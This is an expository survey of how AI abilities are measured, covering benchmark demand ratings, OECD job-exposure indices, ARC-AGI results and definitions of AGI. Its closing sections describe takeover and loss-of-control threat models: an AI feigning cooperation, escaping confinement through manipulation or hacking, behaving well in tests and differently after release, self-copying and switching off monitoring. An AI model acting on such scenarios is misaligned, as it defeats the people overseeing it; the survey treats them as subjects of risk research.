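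This method needs only one system's results, unlike factor analysis or the Epoch Capabilities Index, so adding a new model cannot change the estimates for older ones. The estimates are less reliable at the top of the scale because some models have estimated abilities above 5, where there are no questions to test them. Zhou and colleagues fit each curve with an artificial point at level 20, where they assume no success, and give that point half of the total weight, so an estimate of 5.5 depends partly on this assumption.

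### A question with invented demand levels

Suppose a question says that Priya ordered ten chairs, then raised the order to twelve after Tom, the driver, had gone home. Nobody told him about the change. His van holds five chairs. How many trips does Tom expect to make? The answer is two, because he still thinks there are ten chairs, although twelve would take three trips.

All the levels in this table are invented.

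| Scale | Question's demand | System A's ability | System B's ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal comprehension | 2 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Modelling other minds | 3 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Knowledge of natural science | 0 | 4.5 | 2.0 |

System A has the higher average ability, but its ability to model minds is 0.6 below what the task demands. If the other demands don't affect the result, the chance of success might be 1 ÷ (1 + *e*<sup>−1.5(ability − demand)</sup>), where the steepness of 1.5 is also invented. System A then has a 29% chance of answering correctly, and System B has an 82% chance.

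A tester can also use the profile to predict what would help. If the question stated outright that Tom believes there are ten chairs, the demand for modelling minds might drop to 1, and System A's chance of success would rise to 89%. If the tester tried this and System A still answered "three", the explanation would probably be wrong, even though it had correctly predicted the original failure.

### How accurate the predictions were

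Zhou and colleagues tested 15 language models, the strongest of which was OpenAI's o1. For their main predictions, they trained a random forest for each model instead of subtracting demands from abilities as above. A random forest is a program that averages the outputs of many decision trees. Each forest learned from its model's past successes and failures to turn a question's 19 ratings into a probability of success.

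They compared it with two predictors that had no access to the ratings. One was a random forest that used a numerical summary of each question's words, and the other was a small Llama model fine-tuned on the questions' text.

In the table, discrimination is how often a predictor gives a higher probability to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong, so random guessing scores 0.5. Calibration error is the average difference between the predicted probabilities and the actual success rates. "New tasks" are tasks Zhou and colleagues kept out of the predictor's training.

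| Predictor | Discrimination, familiar tasks | Discrimination, new tasks | Calibration error, familiar tasks | Calibration error, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.011 | 0.022 |
| Summary of the words | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.032 | 0.047 |
| Trained Llama model | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.043 | 0.075 |

On familiar tasks, the predictor that used the ratings was no better than the trained Llama model at telling successes from failures (discrimination), but its probabilities were more accurate (calibration). On new tasks, it had a small lead in discrimination and a larger one in calibration. When Zhou and colleagues withheld entire benchmarks, its discrimination fell to 0.75, and the other two predictors got much worse. The method's advantage is therefore greatest on unfamiliar material, where its predictions are also least reliable. Once the ratings existed, training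 the predictor took four seconds per model, compared with 300 hours for the Llama model.

This is good evidence that demand ratings help predict success, but weaker evidence that the 18 scales measure 18 separate abilities, because Zhou and colleagues got comparable accuracy with only six of them. They also say that atypicality, volume and unguessability, which are not abilities, account for an important part of the predictability.

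The predictions for reasoning models worsened most on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of very hard questions, since o1 answered 84% of the whole set correctly. The best models of 2026 would presumably do better, so the set needs harder questions before it can give a reliable profile of them. Zhou and colleagues say the scales have no upper limit. Researchers could add questions at level 7 or 8, and the estimates for older models would hardly change.

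### The OECD's gap index for occupations

In May 2026 the OECD applied the same idea to whole occupations in *The OECD AI Exposure Measure*. Its AI Capability Gap index compares the level an occupation requires on each of the OECD's nine scales of AI ability with the level AI has reached. A low value means AI is close to having the abilities the occupation requires, which the OECD calls high potential exposure.

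To set the required levels, the OECD planned in 2025 to have experts judge what jobs demand, then use AI and statistical inference to extend those judgements to all the occupations in two databases, the American O*NET and its European counterpart, ESCO. The published index covers about 900 occupations, so it depends on roughly 8,100 required levels.

Suppose a job needs level 4 in social interaction, level 3 in vision and level 3 in object manipulation (these requirements are invented), and AI is at levels 2, 3 and 2. The shortfalls are two, zero and one. The OECD's index appears to add such shortfalls together, which would give this job a gap of three. Some groups of occupations have gaps of about six, which is too high to be an average. The OECD put AI at level 2 or 3 on every scale, and the top level is 5, so no single shortfall can be more than three.

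InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks* (2026) gives these figures from the OECD's analysis.

| Occupational group | Gap index |
|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 0.8 |
| Production | 2.0 |
| Food preparation and serving | 2.5 |
| Sales | 2.6 |
| Legal | 5.8 |
| Educational instruction | 5.8 |
| Community and social service | 6.4 |

Billing clerks, file clerks, bookkeeping clerks, word processors and data entry keyers have gaps at or near zero. The occupations with the largest gaps include chief executives, firefighters, psychiatrists, judges, lawyers, ophthalmologists and anaesthetists.

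A total gap of 2.5 might come from small shortfalls on several scales or from one large shortfall in object manipulation. A robot that often drops plates cannot work as a waiter, even if it does everything else well. AI may therefore be further from doing some jobs with small gaps than from doing parts of a lawyer's work, such as drafting a contract.

Since ratings on different scales can come from different AI systems, even a gap of zero doesn't guarantee that any one product could do the job. The job might need both a chatbot's language ability and a factory robot's grip. The separate results for each scale are more useful here, and the OECD stresses that some occupations are most exposed to language and reasoning systems and others to robots and machine vision.

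Earlier measures did not compare levels in this way. Seamans (2024) describes one he developed with Edward Felten and Manav Raj, which linked ten uses of AI to 52 human abilities and then to 800 occupations. It showed which occupations relied on abilities where AI had made progress, but an occupation could rank high even if AI was still far below the level the work required.

Another approach is to study what people already use AI for. Anthropic did this with millions of conversations with its model Claude. The OECD objects that such data covers only chat and so leaves out much of what people do at work.

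### Matching six AI systems to workplace activities

*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić et al., August 2026) tried to match particular AI systems to kinds of work. Three of its five authors had also worked on the 18 scales, so the study extends that research rather than testing it independently. The consultancy Accenture supported the study.

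Prunty and colleagues drew up a list of 18 abilities to cover the basic mental skills that employers take for granted in adults. They had GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 3 Flash rate about 19,500 benchmark questions on how much of each ability they required. The researchers dropped two abilities because the two models' ratings did not agree, then combined the other 16 into eight groups. They used six AI systems' answers to the questions to estimate each system's level of ability in each group.

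They also surveyed employees and kept 410 of 539 responses, covering six kinds of work from warehousing to programming. Each person chose the five activities that mattered most in their job, such as checking, researching or building rapport. For each activity, they then imagined a "robot helper", chose the five abilities it would need most, and divided 100 points among those abilities.

A system's suitability for an activity is the average of its ability scores, weighted by these points. On the study's logarithmic scale, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 for planning and 4.90 for integrating and controlling information, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 2.37 and 5.06. If an activity depended equally on the two abilities, Pro's suitability would be about 4.6 and Flash's 3.7. Even if integrating and controlling information had 90% of the weight, Pro would be slightly ahead, at 4.84 to 4.79.

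The real results were similar, with Gemini 3.1 Pro first for all 18 activities and Gemini 3 Flash second. Prunty and colleagues explain that the same few abilities, including planning, language and several kinds of memory, had a lot of weight in nearly every activity. The profiles would therefore have been little help in choosing among these six systems, since a single overall score would also have favoured Gemini 3.1 Pro. The order of the other four systems varied more between activities, and GPT-4o mini, for example, did relatively well at building rapport.

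The profiles are more useful for choosing which work to try first. Researching, administration and analysing data ranked highest when Prunty and colleagues combined suitability with how important employees thought each activity was. In one company with 35 usable responses, the best candidates were communicating and researching. Problem solving was also important there, but most of the systems were not well suited to it.

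All six systems were strongest in factual memory, language and social understanding. They were weakest in planning, reasoning about actions and their effects, and keeping track of objects out of sight. These three weakest abilities were also the hardest to tell apart from the others in the statistical model, so the low figures for each are less certain than they look. The questions were mostly text, and the systems had no tools or outside memory.

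Prunty and colleagues tested their statistics on 20 simulated systems with known abilities and recovered the shape of the profiles well, with a correlation of 0.92. They acknowledge that the simulation used the same assumptions as the analysis, so it cannot show that those assumptions are true of real systems. They did not check whether higher suitability scores matched better work in any real job. A company could check this by giving several systems the same set of tasks and having people mark the results without knowing which system produced them. The profiles would be worth the effort if they predicted the marks better than a single overall score did.

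### Ratings that age and judges who disagree

The OECD's latest published ratings of AI were already eighteen months old when its index came out. According to InvestmentNews, if AI's cognitive abilities advanced by even one level, high exposure would spread from clerical work to computing, mathematics, business, finance and parts of management. AI has improved a good deal since 2024, so some of these occupations may already have smaller gaps than the index shows.

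The papers on both measures treat this as a reason to keep ratings of job demands separate from ratings of AI. Job demands change slowly, so researchers can keep those ratings and replace the ones for AI. Prunty and colleagues add that employees know their own work much better than they can predict what an unfamiliar AI system will do. This is a good defence of the design, but it only helps if someone updates the AI ratings.

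The ratings of demands also have problems. In the workplace study, the correlation between the two AI raters was as low as 0.38 for one of the abilities the researchers kept. They point out that even on such abilities, the raters were within one level of each other on at least 74% of questions. A one-level disagreement is small for a single question, but it could matter a great deal in an index where a one-level advance reclassifies entire groups of occupations.

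Employees recruited through companies and those recruited online gave similar answers about what each activity needs (correlation 0.80). They agreed less about where each ability is most useful (0.52). Prunty and colleagues attribute the lower agreement mainly to abilities that few people chose, and calculate that the two groups agreed about as well as two random halves of one group would.

The employees may still be wrong even when they agree. They seldom chose spatial reasoning or keeping track of hidden objects, probably because people do these things without noticing. A warehouse worker, for example, knows without thinking that a box still exists when it is behind another one. If she gives that ability no points, lacking it won't lower a system's suitability score, and the system may then fail at her job. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that limiting people to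 five abilities made it worse.

The points also measure how important an ability is to a job, not how much of it the job requires. A receptionist and a literary translator might both give language 40 points, though the translator needs far more language ability. The scores therefore don't show how likely a system is to succeed at either job, and Prunty and colleagues present them only as a way to choose what to try out. They would prefer to rate work tasks directly, as Zhou and colleagues rate benchmark questions, but say that suitable collections of tasks don't exist for most jobs.

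A more basic difficulty is that people describe what a task demands of a person, and an AI system may do the task differently. Prunty and colleagues note that in programming, people rely on planning and practised skill, but AI systems often succeed by matching patterns. They concede that their method can't reveal when this happens, and that only results from real use would show it.

### Why a small gap doesn't mean a job will disappear

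The OECD does not present its index as a forecast of job losses. According to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, the OECD also expects other factors to matter, including costs, regulation and how employers divide up work. For example, a firm may keep its bookkeeper because the software is expensive to install or because the law requires a person to sign the accounts.

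Jobs with the same title also involve different tasks. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) criticises most existing measures for treating each occupation as a uniform bundle of tasks. *Workers AI exposure across development* (2025) makes separate estimates for 108 countries because the tasks within an occupation vary from place to place. A bookkeeper in a small firm may also answer the phone and chase late payers, and she would still have those duties if software took over the accounts. The OECD may extend its measure to individual tasks and countries, which would partly solve this problem.

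Past measures of exposure have been poor guides to employment. *Artificial Intelligence and Employment*, published in 2022, applied the measure by Felten, Raj and Seamans to 23 countries and found no clear overall relationship between exposure and employment growth. Among occupations with heavy computer use, employment grew faster in the more exposed ones. That study predates ChatGPT and used a different measure, so the new index may do better.

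Recent examples are mixed. Jeffrey Roach, an economist at the American investment firm LPL Financial, notes that demand for bookkeeping has fallen, as its tiny gap would suggest. But he also says that diagnostic imaging centres are hiring because cheaper scans have led to more scans, although many people expected the centres to cut staff as AI took over the analysis.

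## Definitions of general intelligence that use no list

An ability profile depends on someone's choice of abilities, whether it is used to rank AI systems or to predict how well they will do a job. Some researchers avoid that choice by defining intelligence as a single general property, such as success in many different environments or efficiency in learning. Abilities such as memory and planning then matter only as far as they contribute to that property. OpenAI has long used a definition of AGI based on economic value, which also needs no list.

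### Success across all computable environments

Shane Legg, who had suggested the term AGI a few years earlier, and Marcus Hutter collected some 70 informal definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one. On this definition, an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can reach its goals in many different settings. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, then expressed the idea as a formula:

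Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup> *V*<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

- **π** is the agent, which could be a program or a person pressing buttons.
- **μ** is an environment, such as a game. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward.
- ***V*<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>** is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which can't exceed 1.
- ***K*(μ)** is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
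- **2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup>** is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of complexity.
- **Σ<sub>μ</sub>** adds up the weighted rewards over every environment that a computer could simulate.
- **Υ(π)** is the result, the agent's "universal intelligence".

If there were only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 5, their weights would be 1/8 and 1/32, so the simpler one would count four times as much.

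| Agent | Reward in the simpler environment | Reward in the more complex one | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9/8 + 0.1/32 = 0.116 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1/8 + 0.9/32 = 0.041 |

The two agents have opposite strengths, but A scores nearly three times as high as the other. An agent that earned the full reward in the complex environment and none in the simple one would score only 0.031.

Legg and Hutter had to weight environments unequally because there are infinitely many of them. They give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next. Intelligence tests count 10 as correct, so Legg and Hutter think a measure of intelligence should also reward agents that assume simple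 patterns.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. A hospital or a law firm would presumably take far more than 100 bits to describe, so an agent's performance there would barely affect its score.

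Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because there are infinitely many environments and no general method for finding *K*. Being sure that a program is the shortest requires knowing what every shorter program does, but some programs run forever and no general method can identify all of them. Legg and Hutter reply that they are offering a definition and not a test. A test could use a sample of environments and a measure of complexity that also counts running time. Legg later worked on a practical version, described in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

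The score also depends on the "reference machine", the theoretical computer that runs the programs, because a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. Suppose the first environment in the example has a complexity of 6 on a second machine, and the second environment has a complexity of 2. A then scores 0.039 and B scores 0.227, which reverses their ranking.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged this problem but expected it to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that some choices of machine have drastic effects. They considered machines that give a very large weight to an environment that permanently stops all rewards once the agent departs from a chosen pattern of behaviour. With a suitable machine of this kind, even an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily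 close to the maximum. They regard such machines as unnatural, but they knew of no satisfactory way to say which machines are natural.

The measure's main advantage over a list is that it doesn't assume a human mind. Legg and Hutter wondered whether people would score especially well, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses. The disadvantage is that a low score doesn't show why an agent did badly. Deep Blue would score very low because it could only play chess, and an agent that acted at random would score low because it never learned.

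Legg and Hutter's examples show how hard it is to do without a list. One simple agent fails at a game that requires alternating between two actions because it ignores its previous action. Another remembers more but considers only the next reward. It stays at the bottom of a playground slide, where resting earns a small reward, although climbing would earn a larger one a step later. The formula ranks these agents, but Legg and Hutter explain the ranking by weaknesses in memory and planning, which are standard items on lists.

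Legg and Hutter now use their 2007 measure more loosely. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which they co-wrote, informally defines AGI as a system at the level of the median human on most mental tasks. The paper describes its use of the 2007 measure as "not literal" and uses it to support the view that intelligence is a continuum, so AGI needs no precise threshold. Legg also co-wrote DeepMind's list of ten faculties, which is meant for actual testing.

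### Efficiency in learning new skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by skill, because developers can make a system as skilled as they like by giving it built-in knowledge or more training data. A person who plays chess well must have been good at learning it, but a program may owe its skill to the intelligence of its programmers. Chollet therefore thinks that people who complain that the standard for intelligence rises whenever a program meets it are confusing the program with the intelligence that produced it.

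Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. A system's intelligence depends on the range of tasks considered, how much the new tasks differ from those it has already seen, how much relevant knowledge it started with, and how much experience it needed. If two programs learn to play an unfamiliar card game equally well, one after 20 hands and the other after 20,000, the first is more intelligent, unless its developers gave it the strategy in advance. His formal definition also measures information by the length of programs, so it can't be calculated exactly either.

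*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) argues that learning quickly is a sign of intelligence but may not be the whole of it. For example, an experienced doctor who is slow to learn new things may make better diagnoses than a bright student. The doctor would get credit for knowledge on Hendrycks and colleagues' list. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that a definition based on human abilities isn't truly general, a limitation that Chollet acknowledges.

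### From ARC puzzles to games without instructions

Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to test this kind of learning. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one pair, a blue square might drop until it rests on a grey line, and in the next a red cross might do the same. Given a new grid with a green triangle above a line, the solver should draw the triangle resting on the line. The puzzles depend on basic knowledge that is as close as possible to what people are born with, such as the idea of an object.

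This first version, now called ARC-AGI-1, was difficult for AI models for several years. *PotARCin* (2026) describes it as nearly saturated, meaning that the best scores are close to the maximum. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the tests, has verified a score of 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *PotARCin* examines whether models that solve a puzzle can reuse its rule on closely related ones.

ARC-AGI-2 has the same format but is harder to solve by brute computing power. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, the best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles. Accuracy alone is a poor measure of efficiency. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results, found that systems with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency, measured by cost.

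ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games that have no instructions. The player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The test also counts the player's actions. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, and it compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with the median for the people who completed that level.

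| Model and date of result | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, at the March 2026 launch | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, by September 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026, Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

A harness is the software around a model. It determines, among other things, what the model retains from one request to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations, so that the model can build on earlier work.

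Astra's best score with the Standard harness was 62.7%, which cost $26,098 at the maximum reasoning setting. With the adapter, it scored 99.9% at a lower setting for $18,817. Even with reasoning set to "none", it scored 96.7% with the adapter, so the harness made much more difference than the reasoning setting. OpenAI had argued in July that the official harness underestimated its models. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

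Astra's lower score is the right one for comparing it with other models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison, 62.7% with 7.8%, still shows a very large improvement. The higher score is better evidence of what Astra can do in practice, since any developer can use the adapter's features. Burnell and colleagues favour testing whole systems, but concede that this is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator.

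The gap suggests that Astra struggled with the Standard harness largely because it lost track of its earlier work, not because it couldn't understand the games. A separate memory test could have pointed to this weakness directly. The overall score pointed to it only because ARC Prize ran the benchmark in two ways.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that saturating the test would not prove that a system has this ability. The test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. OpenAI says that Astra has now saturated the test. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize accepts that Astra has matched people on this measure but is "not claiming that it is AGI".

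The test is also narrower than Chollet's definition. It counts the actions a model takes in a game but not the knowledge the model brings from training. If a company trained a model on thousands of similar games, that training would count as experience under Chollet's definition but not in the score. The test also doesn't check whether learning lasts. Astra invented a compact notation for keeping track of the games, but according to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, it couldn't build on that notation from one task to the next. A system could therefore get nearly full marks on ARC-AGI-3 and still get zero for long-term memory storage on Hendrycks and colleagues' list.

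### Economic definitions

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition avoids arguments about psychology and concerns something that employers and governments care about. Having or lacking a particular ability matters only if it affects how well a system does that work.

The word "most" is hard to apply because work can be measured by the number of workers or by their wages. In an economy of 60 clerks earning £25,000 each and 40 surgeons earning £100,000 each, a system that outperforms only the clerks can do the work of 60% of the workers, but that work accounts for only 27% of the wages. If the system then makes clerical work very cheap, that share of wages may fall further, although the system is no less capable. The definition also leaves out unpaid work, such as caring for one's own children.

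For several years, OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft, one of its main investors, gave the term AGI legal consequences. The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2024 that the two companies had defined AGI as systems that could generate about $100 billion in profits. Under terms they announced in October 2025, a panel of independent experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Verification would end Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue and some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research. According to Huxiu, a fixed period has since replaced the AGI condition.

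A fixed term is easier to enforce, since nobody needs to agree on what AGI is. Profit is also fairly easy to measure, but it is a poor marker of intelligence because it depends on sales and pricing as well as ability. A narrow product could make a fortune if enough people bought it. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports an even less demanding financial definition from Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia. Huang said AGI had already been achieved, meaning an AI agent that creates an app briefly worth a billion dollars. He put the odds that 100,000 such agents could build Nvidia at zero.

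Economic measures are not much help in finding out what is wrong with a system. Suppose two systems each outperform people at 40% of paid work, but one can't remember last week's instructions and the other can't interpret images. They get the same score, although their developers need to fix different things. The jobs each system fails at would give some clues, but diagnosing the problem from them requires knowing which abilities each job demands, as in the OECD's work on job exposure.

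### The dispute over whether AGI has arrived

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed journalists to "the AGI era" at the launch of Astra on 3 September 2026. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes him as saying that people may look back and conclude that AGI was created at about this time, perhaps with this model. Huxiu reports that when a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that AGI was no longer tied to the agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a mission or spiritual concept. Three days later, Huang announced that AGI had arrived.

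AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". According to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*, the psychologist Gary Marcus replied to Huang by estimating that Astra might meet one or two of ten criteria he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Their list has no official standing, but readers can at least check and dispute each item.

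The evidence that Astra meets an economic definition is weak. TNW reports that in tests by the company Artificial Analysis, Astra improved on long office-type tasks but did worse than before on a set of tasks weighted by economic value. These benchmarks don't measure profits or the share of work that Astra can do, but the results don't show the general advance that its ARC-AGI-3 score might suggest.

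The ARC-AGI-3 result may also be less distinctive than it seemed. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5, released in July, cleared every level using a harness that Nvidia built. Anyone who calls Astra AGI because it saturated the benchmark would have to explain why Opus 5 doesn't qualify too.

The dispute continued after OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September over safety concerns. Live Science reports that outside researchers still doubt that Astra's scores demonstrate general intelligence. ARC Prize is considering how to test AI systems for open-ended innovation and self-improvement, neither of which ARC-AGI-3 measures.

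## From markers of intelligence to dangerous capabilities

Someone worried about harm from AI can ask which of a system's abilities could cause serious damage without deciding whether the system is AGI. Writers on AI risk have made their own lists of such abilities. The early lists came from arguments about how a machine might seize power, and researchers later began testing real models for similar abilities.

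### Six superpowers

In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more capable than people, the philosopher Nick Bostrom picked out six tasks that would matter most to a machine trying to gain power. He called exceptional skill at any of them a "superpower". The roles in this table follow *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to the relevant chapter.

| Superpower | What it would let the system do |
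|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Make itself more intelligent |
| Strategising | Reach distant goals and overcome opposition |
| Social manipulation | Win human support and talk its way out of confinement |
| Hacking | Steal computing power and money, or escape over a network |
| Technology research | Develop weapons and surveillance |
| Economic productivity | Earn money to buy influence and equipment |

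In Bostrom's takeover scenario, the system at first depends on its programmers to improve it. Then it becomes better than they are at designing AI and improves itself until it has the other five superpowers. It makes a long-term plan and hides it, perhaps by pretending to be cooperative. If its developers have confined it, it escapes by manipulation or hacking. It acts openly only when people can no longer stop it, and may then use weapons it has designed.

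The story depends most on the first superpower. Bostrom describes the speed of improvement with a simple formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. In one of his examples, researchers put in constant effort and recalcitrance falls as the system gets better, so its ability doubles every 18 months. Once the system contributes as much effort as the researchers, the next doubling takes seven and a half months. Within about 18 months of that point, its ability grows a thousandfold.

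Bostrom offers this only as an illustration, and the result depends on improvement getting easier. If recalcitrance stayed constant and the system did all the work, its ability would double at a fixed interval. If recalcitrance rose in proportion to ability, the extra difficulty would cancel the extra effort, and ability would grow by the same amount each month.

Members of the reading group disagreed about whether a system would need this superpower. One thought it much more important than the other superpowers. Another replied that a system with superhuman social skills could get human AI researchers to improve it, and could raise money for that purpose through hacking or ordinary business. If one ability can substitute for another, a low score on one item on a risk list is not very reassuring.

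### Three properties in combination

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, puts less weight on a sudden leap in ability. He considers systems with three properties. The first is advanced capability, which means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. The second is agentic planning, which means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. The third is strategic awareness. A system has this if its model of the world is good enough to show what it would gain from power over people and what would happen if they tried to switch it off.

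Carlsmith's central hypothesis is that power helps with almost any objective, so a capable planner will tend to have a reason to seek it. For example, a system trying to finish a long calculation will finish sooner with more computers and won't finish if someone turns it off.

His argument depends on all three properties. A system that doesn't plan has no use for power, and one without strategic awareness can't see how power would help. AlphaGo, for example, plans its moves, but its model of the world covers only the Go board. A system that planned and understood the value of power, but had no advanced capabilities, would probably be easy to stop.

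Carlsmith's definition of planning is also stricter than the one used in most tests. A language model might write an excellent business plan when a user asks for one, but he wouldn't count this as agentic planning unless the model produced the plan to further its own objectives. A high score on Blocksworld therefore doesn't show that a system is capable of agentic planning.

Developers might not need to build such systems. Carlsmith points out that translating languages and classifying proteins don't seem to require planning or strategic awareness. But he thinks both properties are very useful for many other tasks and may emerge from training even if nobody aims for them.

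He estimated a 65% chance that systems with all three properties would be feasible by 2070, but only about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from them by then. (In 2022 he raised the second estimate to more than 10%.) Most of his doubt therefore concerned questions that no list of abilities can answer, such as whether developers will control these systems' objectives and whether people will correct failures in time.

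### Nine capabilities to test for

Shevlane and colleagues wrote their list for people who evaluate real models. They were concerned with extreme harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The middle column of this table lists their nine dangerous capabilities. The other two columns give an ordinary ability that may underlie each capability and a way the capability could lead to harm.

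| Ordinary ability | Dangerous capability | Possible path to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | Cyber-offence | Finding a flaw in a power company's software and using it to cut off electricity |
| Theory of mind, memory | Deception | Posing as a colleague for weeks to obtain passwords |
| Theory of mind, language | Persuasion and manipulation | Talking an employee into breaking a safety rule |
| Forecasting, social understanding | Political strategy | Helping a small group gain power and keep it |
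| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Weapons acquisition | Guiding someone through the production of a pathogen |
| Planning | Long-horizon planning | Running a long operation unsupervised and finding another route when blocked |
| Programming, scientific research | AI development | Building new models that have other dangerous capabilities |
| Self-knowledge | Situational awareness | Behaving well in tests and differently after release |
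| Tool use, control of a computer | Self-proliferation | Copying itself to rented servers and earning money to pay for them |

Dangerous capabilities often differ from ordinary abilities mainly in degree. For example, a model's knowledge of biology is not dangerous when it is just enough to help a student pass an exam, but it becomes dangerous when it is detailed enough to help someone make a weapon.

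These abilities are also fairly loosely connected to dangerous capabilities. Theory of mind ought to help a system persuade people, but most of the AI's advantage in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments seems to have come from speed. A developer who tested only theory of mind could have missed that advantage. Dangerous capabilities therefore need their own tests, even when testers already have good results for the underlying abilities.

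A system may not need every skill required to cause harm. Shevlane and colleagues point out that the user, other people or other AI systems can sometimes supply a missing one. For example, a model that cannot do laboratory work could still contribute to a biological weapon if a person does that work.

### Deception as a social skill

Several of these items also appear in DeepMind's 2026 list of faculties. Burnell and colleagues count deception and persuasion as social skills, along with cooperation and negotiation, though they acknowledge that both can be harmful. They define deception as misleading others by hiding or disguising one's intentions or actions to achieve goals. Their list also includes planning, theory of mind, tool use, and knowledge of one's own abilities and habits, which is close to situational awareness. Allan Dafoe co-wrote both papers, so the overlap is unlikely to be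 an oversight.

As a result, the same finding can count in a system's favour on one list and against it on the other. Skill at deception would raise a system's percentile for social cognition, but it would worry anyone assessing risk. A developer who made a model unable to deceive anyone would also lower its measured intelligence.

Burnell and colleagues' distinction between capabilities and propensities removes part of this conflict. A model that can bluff well at poker but is honest with its users would keep its high score and might be quite safe. But the capability would remain if someone stole the model and trained it to lie.

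### Capabilities for escaping control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, lists seven capabilities relevant to one danger, loss of control. The term covers scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. The capabilities are acting autonomously towards goals, deception, theory of mind, situational awareness, evading oversight, persuasion, and making and maintaining copies of oneself.

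This list includes theory of mind by that name. The ability is worth two points towards Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI Score, and it could help a system predict what its overseers will check. The list omits weapons acquisition and political strategy, probably because it covers ways of escaping human control rather than every way of doing harm.

The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), listed "scheming", defined as finding ways to achieve goals by evading oversight. The 2026 list has "oversight evasion" instead, and according to a note, it defines every capability by a system's observable outputs and their effects. This makes testing easier, because a tester can record that a model switched off a monitoring program without deciding whether it was scheming.

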